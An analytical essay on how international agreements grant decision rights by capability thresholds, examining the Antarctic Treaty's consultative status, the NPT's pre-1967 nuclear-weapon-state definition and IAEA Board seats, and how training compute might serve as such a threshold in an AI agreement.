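# Capability thresholds for decision rights in international agreements, from the Antarctic Treaty to AI training compute

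## Membership, decision rights and the parts of a threshold

An international agreement, such as the Antarctic Treaty, can bind a state without giving it any say over what the agreement requires. Twelve countries signed the treaty in 1959 to keep the continent for peaceful purposes, and others have joined since. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) counts 58 parties, of which only the 29 *consultative parties* take part in decisions. The other 29 have accepted the treaty's principles and the decisions of its regular meetings (Hughes, Gray and Ager, *Attainment of consultative status by parties to the Antarctic Treaty*, 2024).

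On paper, a country that joined the Antarctic Treaty after the original twelve gets a vote by doing substantial scientific research in Antarctica. This kind of rule is a *capability threshold*, which gives a state decision rights or some other privileged status only if the state shows a stated level of capability or activity. Nuclear diplomacy has produced two more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives a special status to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear technology, reserves seats on its governing Board for the members most advanced in that technology. An agreement on artificial intelligence could include a similar rule, possibly based on the amount of computation that a country's developers use to train AI models.

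### Being bound and deciding

*Decision rights* here means the power to vote on, block or amend the rules of an agreement. Under *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), as published by the British government's FCDO, a measure takes effect only when all the parties entitled to attend the meeting have approved it. Only those parties may send inspectors, who can enter any station on the continent. They can also amend the treaty at any time by unanimous agreement among themselves. A party outside this group then has two years from the amendment's entry into force to ratify it, or it counts as having withdrawn from the treaty.

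*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) lists membership and control as separate choices that states make when they set up an institution. Membership is about who belongs, and control is about how the members make collective decisions, mainly through voting rules. An institution can restrict one without restricting the other. Every member of the United Nations has an equal vote in the General Assembly, but only the permanent members of the Security Council can veto the Council's resolutions. The G-7 restricts membership instead, by admitting only rich countries.

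A capability threshold can therefore apply to either membership or control. Koremenos and colleagues imagine states negotiating over trade in cloned human organs. Admitting only countries with advanced medical industries would set a threshold for membership, to which they object on practical grounds that excluded states might evade or undermine the rules. A further question is whether every member should have an equal vote or some should have only a consultative role. A threshold for control lets any state join and binds all that do, which deals with at least part of the problem of outsiders, but it cannot make states want to join if they would have no vote.

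The NPT applies its threshold to control over amendments. Any state may join, according to the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. But an amendment needs a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA Board when the proposal is circulated. The IAEA's threshold therefore affects decision rights under the NPT, because a state that ranks high in civil nuclear technology gets a Board seat and, with it, the power to block amendments.

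### Consensus, veto and weighted votes

The value of a decision right depends on the voting rule. Antarctic meetings work by *consensus*, which Ferrada, in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, describes as the absence of a formal objection, so any one of the 29 Consultative Parties can stop a measure by objecting. At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, an overwhelming majority supported special protection for emperor penguins, but China and Russia opposed it and the proposal failed, as Jiji Press reported in *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*.

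A *veto* is the same blocking power held by only a few states, while the rest can be outvoted. *Weighted voting* gives some members more votes than others. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, the larger economies, which supply the capital, have more votes. A member's share of the votes can amount to a veto if the required majority is high enough. IMF amendments require 85 per cent of the votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough survey. Any member with more than 15 per cent can therefore block an amendment alone, and only the United States holds that much.

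Unanimity protects every state from being outvoted, so states join readily, but it makes decisions slow. Majority voting is quick, but states that expect to be outvoted are harder to recruit. Forethought notes that weighted voting brings in powerful states but leaves weaker members less protected.

The voting rule also affects how willing *incumbents*, the states that already hold decision rights, should be to admit new members. Suppose the 29 consultative parties decided by simple majority. A thirtieth member would cut each one's share of the vote from about 3.4 to 3.3 per cent, which gives them little reason to object. Under consensus, the thirtieth member could block any decision. A threshold that looks easy to pass on paper may therefore be much harder to pass when admission comes with a veto.

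### Four choices in every threshold

Whoever writes a capability threshold has to choose what to measure, when to measure it, how to set the bar, and who decides whether a state has cleared it. The first three fit on one line. State i has decision rights at time t if

x_i(d) ≥ T

where x_i is the state's measured capability, d is the date that the rule names, and T is the bar. The fourth choice hides inside x_i, because the value that counts is the one that the *certifier*, whoever rules on the matter, accepts.

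| Rule | Measure | Date | Bar | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, for states that joined later | Scientific research in Antarctica, such as a station or an expedition | The present, for as long as the research goes on | "Substantial", with no number | The existing consultative parties, by consensus |
| NPT, nuclear-weapon states | Making and exploding a nuclear device | Before 1 January 1967 | One explosion | Nobody named in the treaty |
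| IAEA Board, designated seats | Advancement in atomic technology, including production of source materials (chiefly uranium and thorium) | Every year | Rank: the top ten, plus the leader of any world region that has none of the ten | The outgoing Board |

The date d determines whether a threshold is open or closed. If d is always the present, the threshold is *open*, and a state that falls short today can build up its capability and pass later. In principle, a state that passes can also drop out. The Antarctic Treaty gives a later joiner its rights "during such time as" it shows its interest through research, though the twelve original signatories never face this test. If d is a fixed day in the past, the threshold is *closed*, because nothing a state does can change x_i(d). A country that exploded its first nuclear device on 2 January 1967 would permanently count as a non-nuclear-weapon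 state under the NPT. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no government could read the text and then rush a test to qualify.

The bar can be a fixed amount, a rank or a share. With a fixed amount, any number of states can pass, and the group grows as the capability spreads. With a rank, T is whatever the tenth-placed state has, so the size of the group stays the same and a state can lose its place even as its own capability rises. With a share, T might be a tenth of what the leader has, and the size of the group then depends on how close the other states are to the leader. Rank and share are both *relative thresholds* because they depend on other states' capabilities. The IAEA's regional clause modifies its ranking slightly, since the leader of a region with no top-ten member gets a seat even if an eleventh-placed state elsewhere is far ahead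 of it.

The Antarctic threshold depends on the word "substantial", which states can interpret differently. When Canada applied for consultative status again in 2026, Russia questioned whether Canada's research was substantial enough, given that the country has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure and no fully developed national programme. Ferrada points out that the treaty does not define the required level in detail. It gives only two examples, a station and an expedition, and does not say that a state must have either.

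Choosing the measure stops being a technical job once "capability" covers more than one thing. Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a negotiating history of the IAEA Board, recounts how an expert group set up in 1995 found fair support for a list of criteria for "most advanced" but could not agree on how to weigh them against one another.

Whoever sets the weights can decide which state wins, and every government can work out which weights suit it. Suppose state A scores 9 for reactors and 2 for uranium, and state B scores 5 and 8. If reactors count for 70 per cent of the total and uranium for the rest, A wins by 6.9 to 5.9. If reactors count for 40 per cent, B wins by 6.8 to 4.8.

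The remaining part of a threshold is the certifier, who decides which states meet it. In 1956, while twelve states were drafting the IAEA's Statute, Egypt argued that countries claiming a seat for their superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. The Statute requires no such proof. The outgoing Board designates the most advanced members, and most of the states that benefit sit on that Board. In Antarctic practice, incumbents similarly judge applicants. The NPT manages without a certifier because its test is a nuclear explosion before a given date, which is hard to dispute. Crude measures seem to have an advantage here, because it matters less who applies a test when the test requires less judgment.

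### Conduct, affinity and payment

Agreements also sort states by *conduct*, *affinity* and *payment*, and these tests are easy to mistake for capability thresholds. They differ in what a government on the outside has to do to get in. Under a conduct test it has to meet certain standards or keep the rules, under an affinity test it has to be like-minded, and under a payment test it has to pay dues. Under a capability threshold it has to build something.

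The IAEA Statute ties membership and decision rights to capability, conduct and payment. Designated Board seats depend on capability. Conduct matters both at admission, when the Agency must judge a state able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership, and afterwards. If a member persistently breaks the rules, the General Conference can suspend it by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. A member whose unpaid contributions reach two years' worth loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

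These tests can conflict. In June 2026 the Board designated its most advanced members for the coming year, including Russia. In a statement published by its diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), the European Union acknowledged that the decision rested on the Statute's article on designated seats, but called it unacceptable that a designated member should go on violating the territorial integrity of another IAEA member, Ukraine. The two positions are consistent, because the article ranks states by technology, regardless of their conduct. To make good behaviour a condition of a designated seat, the drafters would have had to add it separately.

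Affinity seldom appears in a treaty's wording. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe, which supporters saw partly as a way of bringing new members symbolically into "the West". More often, affinity influences the certifier's decision. According to Ferrada, an applicant for consultative status in Antarctica must show substantial research, have bound itself to the treaty's Environmental Protocol, and be accepted by every existing consultative party. The research requirement tests capability and the Protocol requirement is a commitment about conduct, but the consensus requirement lets governments consider anything else they care about. Belarus, which has supported Russia's war against Ukraine, applied to join the consultative parties, which include Ukraine. The official report of the 2024 meeting gave "current political circumstances" as a reason for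 the lack of agreement.

Payment and capability are harder to separate where votes are weighted. World Bank votes follow members' shares of its capital, which is close to a pure payment rule. IMF votes follow quotas, which partly reflect capability as well as payment because the quota formula includes the size of a member's economy, its openness and its reserves. Weighting also removes the sharp cutoff of a threshold, where a state just below T gets no vote. With proportional weights, a state's share of the vote is x_i divided by the total for all members, so each small gain in capability slightly increases its influence.

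### The yardstick proposed for AI

*Training* is the stage at which a developer builds an AI model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. FLOP here counts total operations, while chip makers use the similar abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second.

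Training compute is an appealing yardstick for much the same reason as the NPT's criterion of a nuclear explosion. It is a single number, so nobody has to agree first on how to weight several measures. The alternative is to count *frontier developers*, the organisations that train models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Laws define the term differently, and the words "of the day" make it relative, since a company whose models stop improving will no longer qualify as others advance.

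Either version needs all four choices. The measure could be a country's largest single training run, its total training compute over a year, or the chips it would need for such a run. A fixed qualifying date would close the group to later entrants, while letting countries qualify at any time would give them a reason to keep adding compute. If the threshold were a fixed number of FLOP, more countries would pass it as chips improved, whereas a threshold set as a share of the leader's compute would rise as that compute grew. Somebody would also have to check figures that companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

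Compute is also harder to attribute to a state than nuclear tests or Antarctic stations. Governments conduct nuclear tests and run most Antarctic stations, so it is usually clear which state they count for. Companies train AI models, and a company based in one country can train a model in a data centre in another, on chips owned by a firm from a third. To define x_i, the agreement therefore needs an *attribution rule* that determines which of the three countries the training run counts for.

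## The Antarctic Treaty: votes for states that do substantial research

Sixty-seven nations took part in the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran in 1957 and 1958. The twelve that had scientists working in the Antarctic region signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, as Hughes and Hughes recount in *Ireland and the Antarctic Treaty System* (2024). They had shown an interest in the continent that most countries had not, and Walton (2017), in *Achieving Consultative Party Status*, finds it not unreasonable that they thought themselves best able to manage it. They gave themselves permanent seats and set a test for any country that later wanted one.

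### Article IX(2) and the later rules

Under Article IX(2), a state that joined after the original twelve may send representatives to the decision-making meetings "during such time as" it "demonstrates its interest in Antarctica by conducting substantial scientific research activity there". Belgium, an original signatory, would keep its vote if it closed its Antarctic programme, but on the wording of the article, Poland, which joined later, would lose its vote if it did the same.

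Much of the later argument is about two words, "substantial", which is undefined, and "there", which seems to require work in Antarctica itself. That requirement would make it harder for a country to qualify if its scientists mostly analyse satellite data or work on samples at home. Although the article gives a state an entitlement, the treaty names nobody to check whether the state has met the conditions for it.

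The Environmental Protocol of 1991, which bans mining on the continent, added a condition that is much easier to check. Since the Protocol took effect in 1998, its Article 22(4) has barred states from becoming consultative parties until they join the Protocol. In 2023 the treaty had 56 parties and the Protocol had 42, according to the *ATCM XLV Final Report*, the official record of that year's Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting in Helsinki. So 14 states could not have gained a vote that year without first joining the Protocol, however much research they did.

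The consultative parties turned down Venezuela in 2016, and several of them wanted clearer criteria for the research test. In 2017 they adopted guidelines on the procedure and the evidence, in Decision 2 (2017). Shibata (2024), in *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process*, reads the guidelines as giving weight to what a country's scientists produce, such as peer-reviewed papers, and asks whether this is "a major deviation" from a treaty article about activity in Antarctica. Ferrada judges that the guidelines did not remove politics from the final decision.

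### Poland and the dispute of 1977

Poland joined the treaty in June 1961. In 1977, when it had a station and had done three years of research, it asked for the right to vote. Until then, nobody had needed to decide who would judge whether a state's research was substantial enough.

On a literal reading of the treaty, a state that did substantial research could simply have attended the consultative meetings. Pannatier (1994), in *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty*, quotes the international lawyer Arthur Watts, who thought that a state should not be able to judge its own research adequate and then take a seat. But he also thought the states that already had votes should not invent an admission procedure if it would restrict a right that the treaty confers.

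According to Shibata, a professor of international law, Britain wanted admission, in which the states that already have votes choose who joins them. The United States wanted acknowledgement, in which those states only confirm that a newcomer has met the condition, and Shibata says the American view prevailed. Walton, however, says that supporters of a discretionary admission test won against those who thought that a station or an expedition gave a state an automatic right to a vote.

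Shibata is formally right that the decision was a finding of fact, because the meeting that considered Poland's case had to decide "whether to acknowledge that the acceding State in question has met the requirements". But as Shibata also notes, every consultative party had to agree. Since any one of the dozen parties could block the finding, the procedure worked much like an admission vote, and Walton describes this part of the settlement.

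Later practice looks more like admitting a state than confirming a fact about it. In every case that Pannatier examined, the state's status began on the day the incumbents agreed to it. If they were only confirming a fact, its rights would date from the day it opened its station or sent its expedition. Pannatier concludes that the incumbents decide case by case whether to let a state into their "club", and cites one scholar who thought it highly doubtful that the procedure was legal under the treaty.

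Whether voting status is a right or a favour matters most when the states that already have a vote want to refuse an applicant. If it is a right, they have to argue that the applicant's research falls short, but they can refuse a favour for any reason.

The procedure used for Poland became the model. An applicant notifies the United States, which keeps the treaty's official records, and sends evidence of its research. The United States circulates the file, and the consultative parties then decide by consensus, originally at a special meeting and now at the regular annual one. In the period Pannatier covers, applicants also declared that they would approve all the recommendations from earlier meetings. A newcomer therefore had to accept decades of rules it had no vote on before it could vote on new ones. Shibata defends this on the grounds that old and new members should operate under the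 same rules.

### What counted as substantial

For years, the states that already had votes expected applicants to have a permanent station and did not consider taking part in joint expeditions enough. A station was expensive, especially for developing countries. In 1987, after a proposal from the United States, they agreed that an applicant should submit its past research and publications, its current and planned programmes, and a description of how it managed them and through which institutions. Applicants still did not know how many publications or how much spending would be enough.

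A neutral judge might have helped. The obvious candidate was the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR), which coordinates international research on the continent. According to Walton, SCAR refused several requests for its opinion on the quality of applicants' science because giving one would have been too overtly political.

Two applications in 1989 came close to a natural experiment on whether a state needed a station to become a consultative party. That October, the consultative parties failed to agree on admitting either Ecuador or the Netherlands, the first applicants they had turned down. Ecuador opened a station on Greenwich Island, in the South Shetland Islands, in March 1990. The Netherlands neither built a station nor planned to. It relied on its scientists' past research, some of it done with other countries' expeditions, and on a programme of environmental impact studies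 for which it planned to rent much of Poland's Arctowski station. Both countries became consultative parties on 19 November 1990.

Pannatier calls the Dutch case an important precedent. The incumbents were negotiating the Environmental Protocol at the time, and it would have been odd to protect the continent from damage while requiring every new member to build on it. The Netherlands had arranged to use another country's station, and it later worked from a laboratory at Britain's Rothera base, so its admission showed only that an applicant need not own a station. It did not settle whether an applicant needs some regular presence in Antarctica, a question that came up again with Canada.

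### Did states build stations to win the vote?

The dates of accession and admission give some idea of how closely stations and votes went together.

| State | Joined the treaty | Gained a vote | Station at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | June 1961 | July 1977 | Its own |
| Brazil | May 1975 | September 1983 | None when the incumbents considered its application |
| India | August 1983 | September 1983 | None when the incumbents considered its application |
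| China | June 1983 | October 1985 | Its own, which opened in February 1985 |
| Ecuador | September 1987 | November 1990 | Its own, which opened in March 1990 |
| Netherlands | March 1967 | November 1990 | None, but it planned to rent space |
| Ukraine | October 1992 | May 2004 | One that it took over from Britain in 1996 |

Ecuador is the clearest case of a state building a station to qualify for a vote. The states that already had votes could not agree that Ecuador's activities met the requirement. Ecuador had a station within five months, and they then gave it a vote. China's Great Wall Station, on King George Island, also opened shortly before China got its vote. Pannatier says that Uruguay, Peru and Ecuador each set up a base to satisfy the criterion, and calls the quality of their science questionable.

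Pannatier concludes that every applicant before 1990 had to establish a station, but by Pannatier's own account Brazil and India had none when the incumbents considered their applications. Applicants usually needed a station, but the incumbents could waive that requirement.

Governments also had other reasons to build bases. According to work on Latin American geopolitics that Pannatier cites, states in the region wanted a presence in Antarctica in case its resources became exploitable, and a base would have served that purpose with or without a vote. The evidence about motives is mostly timing, because governments rarely announce that they are building a base to gain a vote. Türkiye came fairly close in 2025, when its industry minister spoke of a planned scientific base and the goal of consultative status together, as TRT World's *Türkiye eyes active role in Antarctica's future* reported.

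The location of the stations also suggests that states built them to gain a vote. Many states chose the South Shetland Islands, especially King George Island, because few other parts of Antarctica are as easy to reach. About half of all research stations are in the northern Antarctic Peninsula and its offshore islands, according to *Demonstration of "substantial research activity" to acquire consultative status* (Gray and Hughes, 2016). This doesn't prove that the stations were there for the vote, since a government that cares only about science would also like a cheap site. But clustered stations add less to knowledge than the same stations would if they were spread out. Recognising this problem, the consultative parties agreed in 1987 that new stations should go where they would do the most for science and should not devalue the programmes of existing ones.

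Most stations stand on scarce ice-free ground near the coast, which penguins and seals also use. Gray and Hughes list wildlife disturbance, habitat destruction, pollution and the introduction of foreign species among the recorded effects. In 2023 the treaty's environmental committee was still drawing attention to the spread of non-native species on King George Island. The voting rule was meant to reward research, but it also rewarded building stations, and some of that construction damaged the environment that researchers had come to study.

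The link between building a station and gaining consultative status has loosened since the Dutch precedent. Gray and Hughes count five new consultative parties since 1990, of which three built their own stations and two, the Netherlands and Ukraine, did not.

### Malaysia's challenge at the United Nations

The incumbents most likely let Brazil and India in without stations because of criticism at the United Nations. From 1983 the General Assembly debated the "Question of Antarctica" every year, at the urging of countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc. These countries argued that Antarctica was part of the common heritage of mankind, and that the few states running it did not represent the rest of the world.

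Pannatier quotes Malaysia's ambassador, Zain-Azraai, who argued that the consultative parties' rights were "exclusive" because nobody else could make decisions, "total" because they covered all activities on the continent, and "unaccountable" because no other body could review the parties' decisions.

The jurist Lucius Caflisch raised a narrower objection that is harder to answer. Giving votes to states that do research may have made sense when the treaty meetings dealt mostly with science. As the meetings took up environmental protection, it became less clear why a research programme should entitle a state to make the rules, since a country with no scientists in Antarctica can still have a stake in what happens to the ice.

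Pannatier thinks most of the criticism was unjustified. Any UN member could join the treaty, and its 41 parties at the time represented most of the world's population. Science was still the main activity on the continent, so Pannatier argues that decisions should stay with the states that knew the continent and had kept it stable for thirty years. The record of stability is a serious argument, but the treaty's openness is a weaker one, because Malaysia's complaint was about who could decide and joining alone did not give a state a vote.

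The incumbents made some concessions. In 1983 they invited the parties without votes to attend the next meeting, and two years later they made the invitation permanent. They also admitted Brazil and India in September 1983. India had joined the treaty only 24 days earlier, whereas Poland had waited sixteen years. Pannatier reads the two admissions as an answer to the critics, and judges that the research of Brazil, India, China, Uruguay and Ecuador was well below that of the first two applicants, Poland and West Germany. That reading of the admissions is an inference, but the timing fits it well. "Substantial" was vague enough for the incumbents to accept less research when excluding an influential country looked riskier than admitting it.

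By the early 1990s the debate at the UN was dying down. Malaysia itself joined the treaty on 31 October 2011, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Evolution of the Antarctic Treaty System*, and could take part in the treaty discussions from the following year, though it still has no vote.

The test may also discourage some countries from joining. Ireland produces a good deal of Antarctic research for a country outside the treaty, and some of its politicians have campaigned for twenty years for it to join. Hughes and Hughes suggest that the legal and administrative work might look like a poor use of resources when membership brings no say in decisions. But the effect looks small. The treaty had 41 parties when Pannatier wrote and has 58 now, and nearly all of the newcomers joined without a vote. Parties without a vote can attend the meetings and submit papers, and Hughes and Hughes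 warn against underestimating their influence.

### Measuring the research itself

Gray and Hughes judged countries' research by counting papers instead of buildings. They searched Scopus, a database of scientific publications, for papers from 2011 to 2015 that mentioned Antarctica or the seas around it, and found 13,701. They had to refine the search because about 1,000 papers in an early version were about a yeast, *Candida antarctica*. They then compared 63 countries: the 29 consultative parties, the 24 other parties at the time and ten states outside the treaty. Each paper counted once for every country with an author on it.

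They first checked whether countries with larger stations publish more research, measuring size by the number of beds. Over the five years, countries produced between 0.29 and 41.3 papers per bed, with the highest ratio belonging to the Netherlands, which borrowed its beds from Britain. Among the countries that published more, papers mostly rose with beds, although Argentina, Russia and Chile produced far fewer papers per bed than the others. Among the small programmes, there was no obvious relationship between beds and papers. Most applicants have small programmes, so a station is weakest as evidence of research in the very cases where the states that already have votes have relied on it.

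Gray and Hughes then tried three measures of output. The total number of papers and "national focus", the share of a country's scientific papers that concern Antarctica, both distinguished the consultative parties from other countries, but citations per paper did not. The median consultative party had 397 papers and a focus of 0.181 per cent. Among the non-consultative parties, Canada had 713 papers and Denmark had a focus of 0.185 per cent.

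The Czech Republic, which had won its vote in 2014, is a better comparison. It had 153 papers and a focus of 0.149 per cent. Canada, Denmark and Switzerland each had more papers, between 213 and 713, and their focus ranged from 0.147 to 0.185 per cent. If the Czech research was substantial, theirs probably was too.

Counting papers also has problems as a test. One author on a large international team earns a country the same credit as a whole expedition, and a paper based on satellite images counts even if none of its authors went to Antarctica. A government that thinks "there" means physical presence could accept every number in the study and still vote against Canada.

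In 2024 Hughes and colleagues returned to the question because Venezuela, Belarus and Canada had all applied more than once and failed. They examined the recent output of the five newest consultative parties and of the ten non-voting parties most involved in Antarctic affairs, along with memberships of scientific and logistical bodies. They found that the very low output incumbents accepted more than twenty years ago no longer seems to be enough. They also thought several of the ten were well placed to succeed once wider geopolitical tensions eased.

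Whether a higher bar or worse politics better explains a failure to gain a vote depends on the applicant. Canada's publication output was well above the median for states that already had votes a decade ago, so a rising publication standard cannot explain its failure.

### A status that no state has lost

Article IX(2) implies that a state will lose its vote if it stops doing substantial research, but no state has lost its vote for that reason. The only state to lose consultative status is East Germany, in 1990, when it merged with West Germany, which was already a consultative party.

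The treaty has no procedure for reviewing whether a consultative party still qualifies, and the parties have never agreed on one. Gray and Hughes point out that decisions need consensus, so a state would have to agree that its own research was inadequate. Some consultative parties scored low on both of Gray and Hughes's useful measures but faced no consequences. In practice, the threshold applies only when a state seeks consultative status, which gives incumbents an advantage they also have in other agreements.

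No state has become a consultative party since the Czech Republic became the 29th in 2014. Ukraine became the 28th in 2004, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Ukraine comes to the Party*.

### The deadlock from 2022 to 2026

Belarus applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021, with very different records. Belarus told the Helsinki meeting in 2023 that it had sent 15 seasonal expeditions, with more than 90 of its own scientists, and had built a station in East Antarctica in 2015. It had published several books and dozens of articles. Canada had no Antarctic station, but its researchers had written about 1,500 articles on Antarctica and the Southern Ocean. The United States confirmed that both applicants had complied with the 2017 guidelines, according to the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's report. The parties still failed to agree on Belarus, and Canada postponed its case for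 a year because it understood that nobody had changed position since 2022.

The objections at the next meeting, in Kochi in 2024, showed the same contrast. According to the official report, as quoted by Shibata, some parties were concerned about the quality of Belarus's science and the diversity of its programme. Some thought that Canada had too few scientific and operational activities in the system governments use to report their Antarctic work. The objectors therefore judged Belarus by its results and Canada by its presence. Both standards have some basis in the rules, but nobody has settled how to weigh them, so a government can apply whichever one the applicant fails to meet.

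The dispute of 1977 also bears on the other reason in the Kochi report for refusing Belarus, the "current political circumstances" of the war in Ukraine. If the consultative parties only acknowledge that a state has done the research, the war should be irrelevant. Ukraine and some European states therefore looked for a legal basis for taking it into account. They cited the treaty's references to the UN Charter and Article X, which requires parties to try to prevent activity in Antarctica that is contrary to the treaty's principles.

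Shibata finds this reasoning "extremely tenuous" and worries that a future objector could use any alleged breach of the Charter against any applicant. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the fact that Russia, which launched the invasion, keeps its permanent seat, while Belarus cannot get a seat because it helped. Shibata would limit the precedent to cases where an applicant actively assists one consultative party's aggression against another. Rémont (2024), in *An evolution of the System towards the establishment of safeguards*, is more open to the change and wonders whether bringing in the Charter might be a useful step towards governance under the United Nations.

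At the 2025 meeting in Milan, the parties again reached no consensus on Belarus or Canada (Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Host Country Communique*, 2025). Türkiye and Colombia then applied as well. In May 2026, at Hiroshima, the parties considered Belarus, Canada and Türkiye and admitted none. Colombia's request had met a procedural problem over its place on the agenda, and the parties postponed it to the next meeting.

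According to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the discussions were constructive and the meeting considered each candidate on its own merit. Besides Russia's doubts about Canada, Ferrada reports concerns only about Belarus, specifically the visibility of its research, its narrow geographical focus and its lack of partners beyond Russia. Türkiye had strong support and, according to a Lowy Institute analysis, seemed to come close to approval in private talks.

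It is less clear why Türkiye was not admitted. Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center offered one explanation, reported in the Odessa Journal's *Antarctic Treaty backing for Ukraine-led protected sites*. Ukraine supported Canada and Türkiye but wanted to postpone Belarus's application. According to the centre, India replied that all the applicants were equally deserving, so the meeting should admit all of them or none. The head of the centre compared this to the tactics of terrorist regimes and complained about abuse of the veto, although Ukraine was relying on the same consensus rule to delay Belarus. The substance of the meetings is closed to the press, as Daily Maverick (2026) complained, and the only source here for India's position is a government that opposed it.

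If the account is right, the all-or-none approach meant that Türkiye could get in only if nobody objected to Belarus or Canada either. Had the parties judged the applications separately, only an objection to Türkiye itself would have kept it out. Ferrada describes how, even without an explicit package, opposition to either Belarus or Canada made opposition to the other more likely. Japan, as host, urged the parties to keep the cases apart, but it could not stop a government from voting against one applicant because of another.

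Linking the requests could eventually help the applicants, since a package that gave each side something might pass where separate requests would not. For now, Ukraine has little reason to accept a package that includes Belarus. The Lowy Institute also notes that many delegations had instructions to limit or avoid contact with the Russians, which makes any bargain harder to reach. The applicants' next chance is in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

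## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a category closed on 1 January 1967

The NPT leaves much less room for argument than the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties can debate the word "substantial" every time a new state applies. Article IX(3), in the text published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition: the United States, Russia (which took the Soviet Union's place), Britain, France and China.

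### An act and a date

The definition requires a state to have made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) reprints the first American draft, of August 1965, which instead defined a "nuclear State" as one with "independent power to use nuclear weapons" on a date that the drafters left blank.

Outsiders would find that power hard to verify. In about 1967, Israel secretly acquired the ability to build a nuclear device, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2025). Under the 1965 wording, the parties might have had to decide whether a government that admitted nothing belonged in the class. A test based on manufacture alone would have been little better. Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, described manufacture as a long ladder with many rungs, and asked on which rung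 the treaty should place its ban. An explosion is a step that other countries can detect.

The cutoff date first appeared in the draft of 24 August 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union wrote as co-chairs of the negotiating committee in Geneva. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999) explains in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that without the date, a state that built nuclear weapons after the treaty took effect could have joined the category of nuclear powers. The definition went into the final treaty unchanged.

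Without the cutoff date, a non-nuclear state could escape its promise not to build a bomb by building and exploding one. It would then meet the definition of a nuclear-weapon state, and the promise binds only non-nuclear states. An open threshold makes some sense in Antarctica because the parties want more research there, but a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons can hardly give a better status to states that acquire them.

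The choice of date was less principled. The co-chairs set the cut-off after the first test by China, the last state to have tested. China had exploded that device in October 1964, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) recounts from declassified American documents. A cut-off at the start of 1964 would have put China where India is now, with nuclear weapons but legally a non-nuclear-weapon state.

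### What the five states get

The treaty grants its main privilege, permission to keep nuclear weapons, mostly by omission. Article II bars non-nuclear states from making or acquiring them, while Article I only bars the five nuclear-weapon states from giving them to anyone else or helping non-nuclear states get them. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, considers the idea that only these five may possess nuclear weapons central to the treaty. The five may also build more, and Shaker points out that they may help one another, as the United States helped Britain. India objected that such help could let the less advanced nuclear powers catch up.

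The five are also exempt from compulsory *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article III requires safeguards for all peaceful nuclear activities in non-nuclear states. According to a law article, *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the United States offered to accept safeguards everywhere except at sites with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer, but the Soviet Union did not.

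The decision right is the veto over amendments in Article VIII(2), not either of these privileges. The five nuclear-weapon states share this veto with the parties on the IAEA's Board. Any party can propose an amendment, and a conference meets to consider it if a third of the parties ask. Approval requires the votes of a majority of the parties, currently 96 of 191, including every state with a veto. The amendment takes effect only after a majority, again including all of these states, has ratified it. A state with a veto can therefore block an amendment at the vote or afterwards, by not ratifying it.

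The five nuclear-weapon states can veto amendments for as long as they remain in the treaty, but a non-nuclear state can veto only those circulated while it sits on the IAEA Board of Governors.

An amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, so the other parties could not use one to make the five disarm, even without the veto. Romania proposed this rule in October 1967 to replace a draft under which amendments would have bound every party. The veto does prevent the other parties from changing the text among themselves, including the definition of a nuclear-weapon state. Recognising India as one would take an amendment, which China alone could block. Dombey observes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the parties have never amended the treaty.

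On other questions the five have no special vote. The treaty let a simple majority of the parties decide, after 25 years, how long to extend it. The conferences that review the treaty every five years try to adopt their final documents by consensus, which any party can block, whether it is France or Iran.

### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to states whose position is less obvious.

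| State | Weapons record | Nuclear-weapon state under Article IX(3)? | Relation to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | First test in 1960 | Yes | Joined in August 1992 |
| China | First test in October 1964 | Yes | Joined in March 1992 |
| India | Tests in 1974 and 1998 | No | Never joined |
| Pakistan | Tests in 1998 | No | Never joined |
| Israel | Secret capability from about 1967 | No | Never joined |
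| South Africa | Built six devices, exploded none | No | Joined in July 1991, after dismantling them |
| Ukraine | Had Soviet weapons on its territory | No | Joined in December 1994 |
| North Korea | Developed weapons and tested them | No | Announced its withdrawal in January 2003 |

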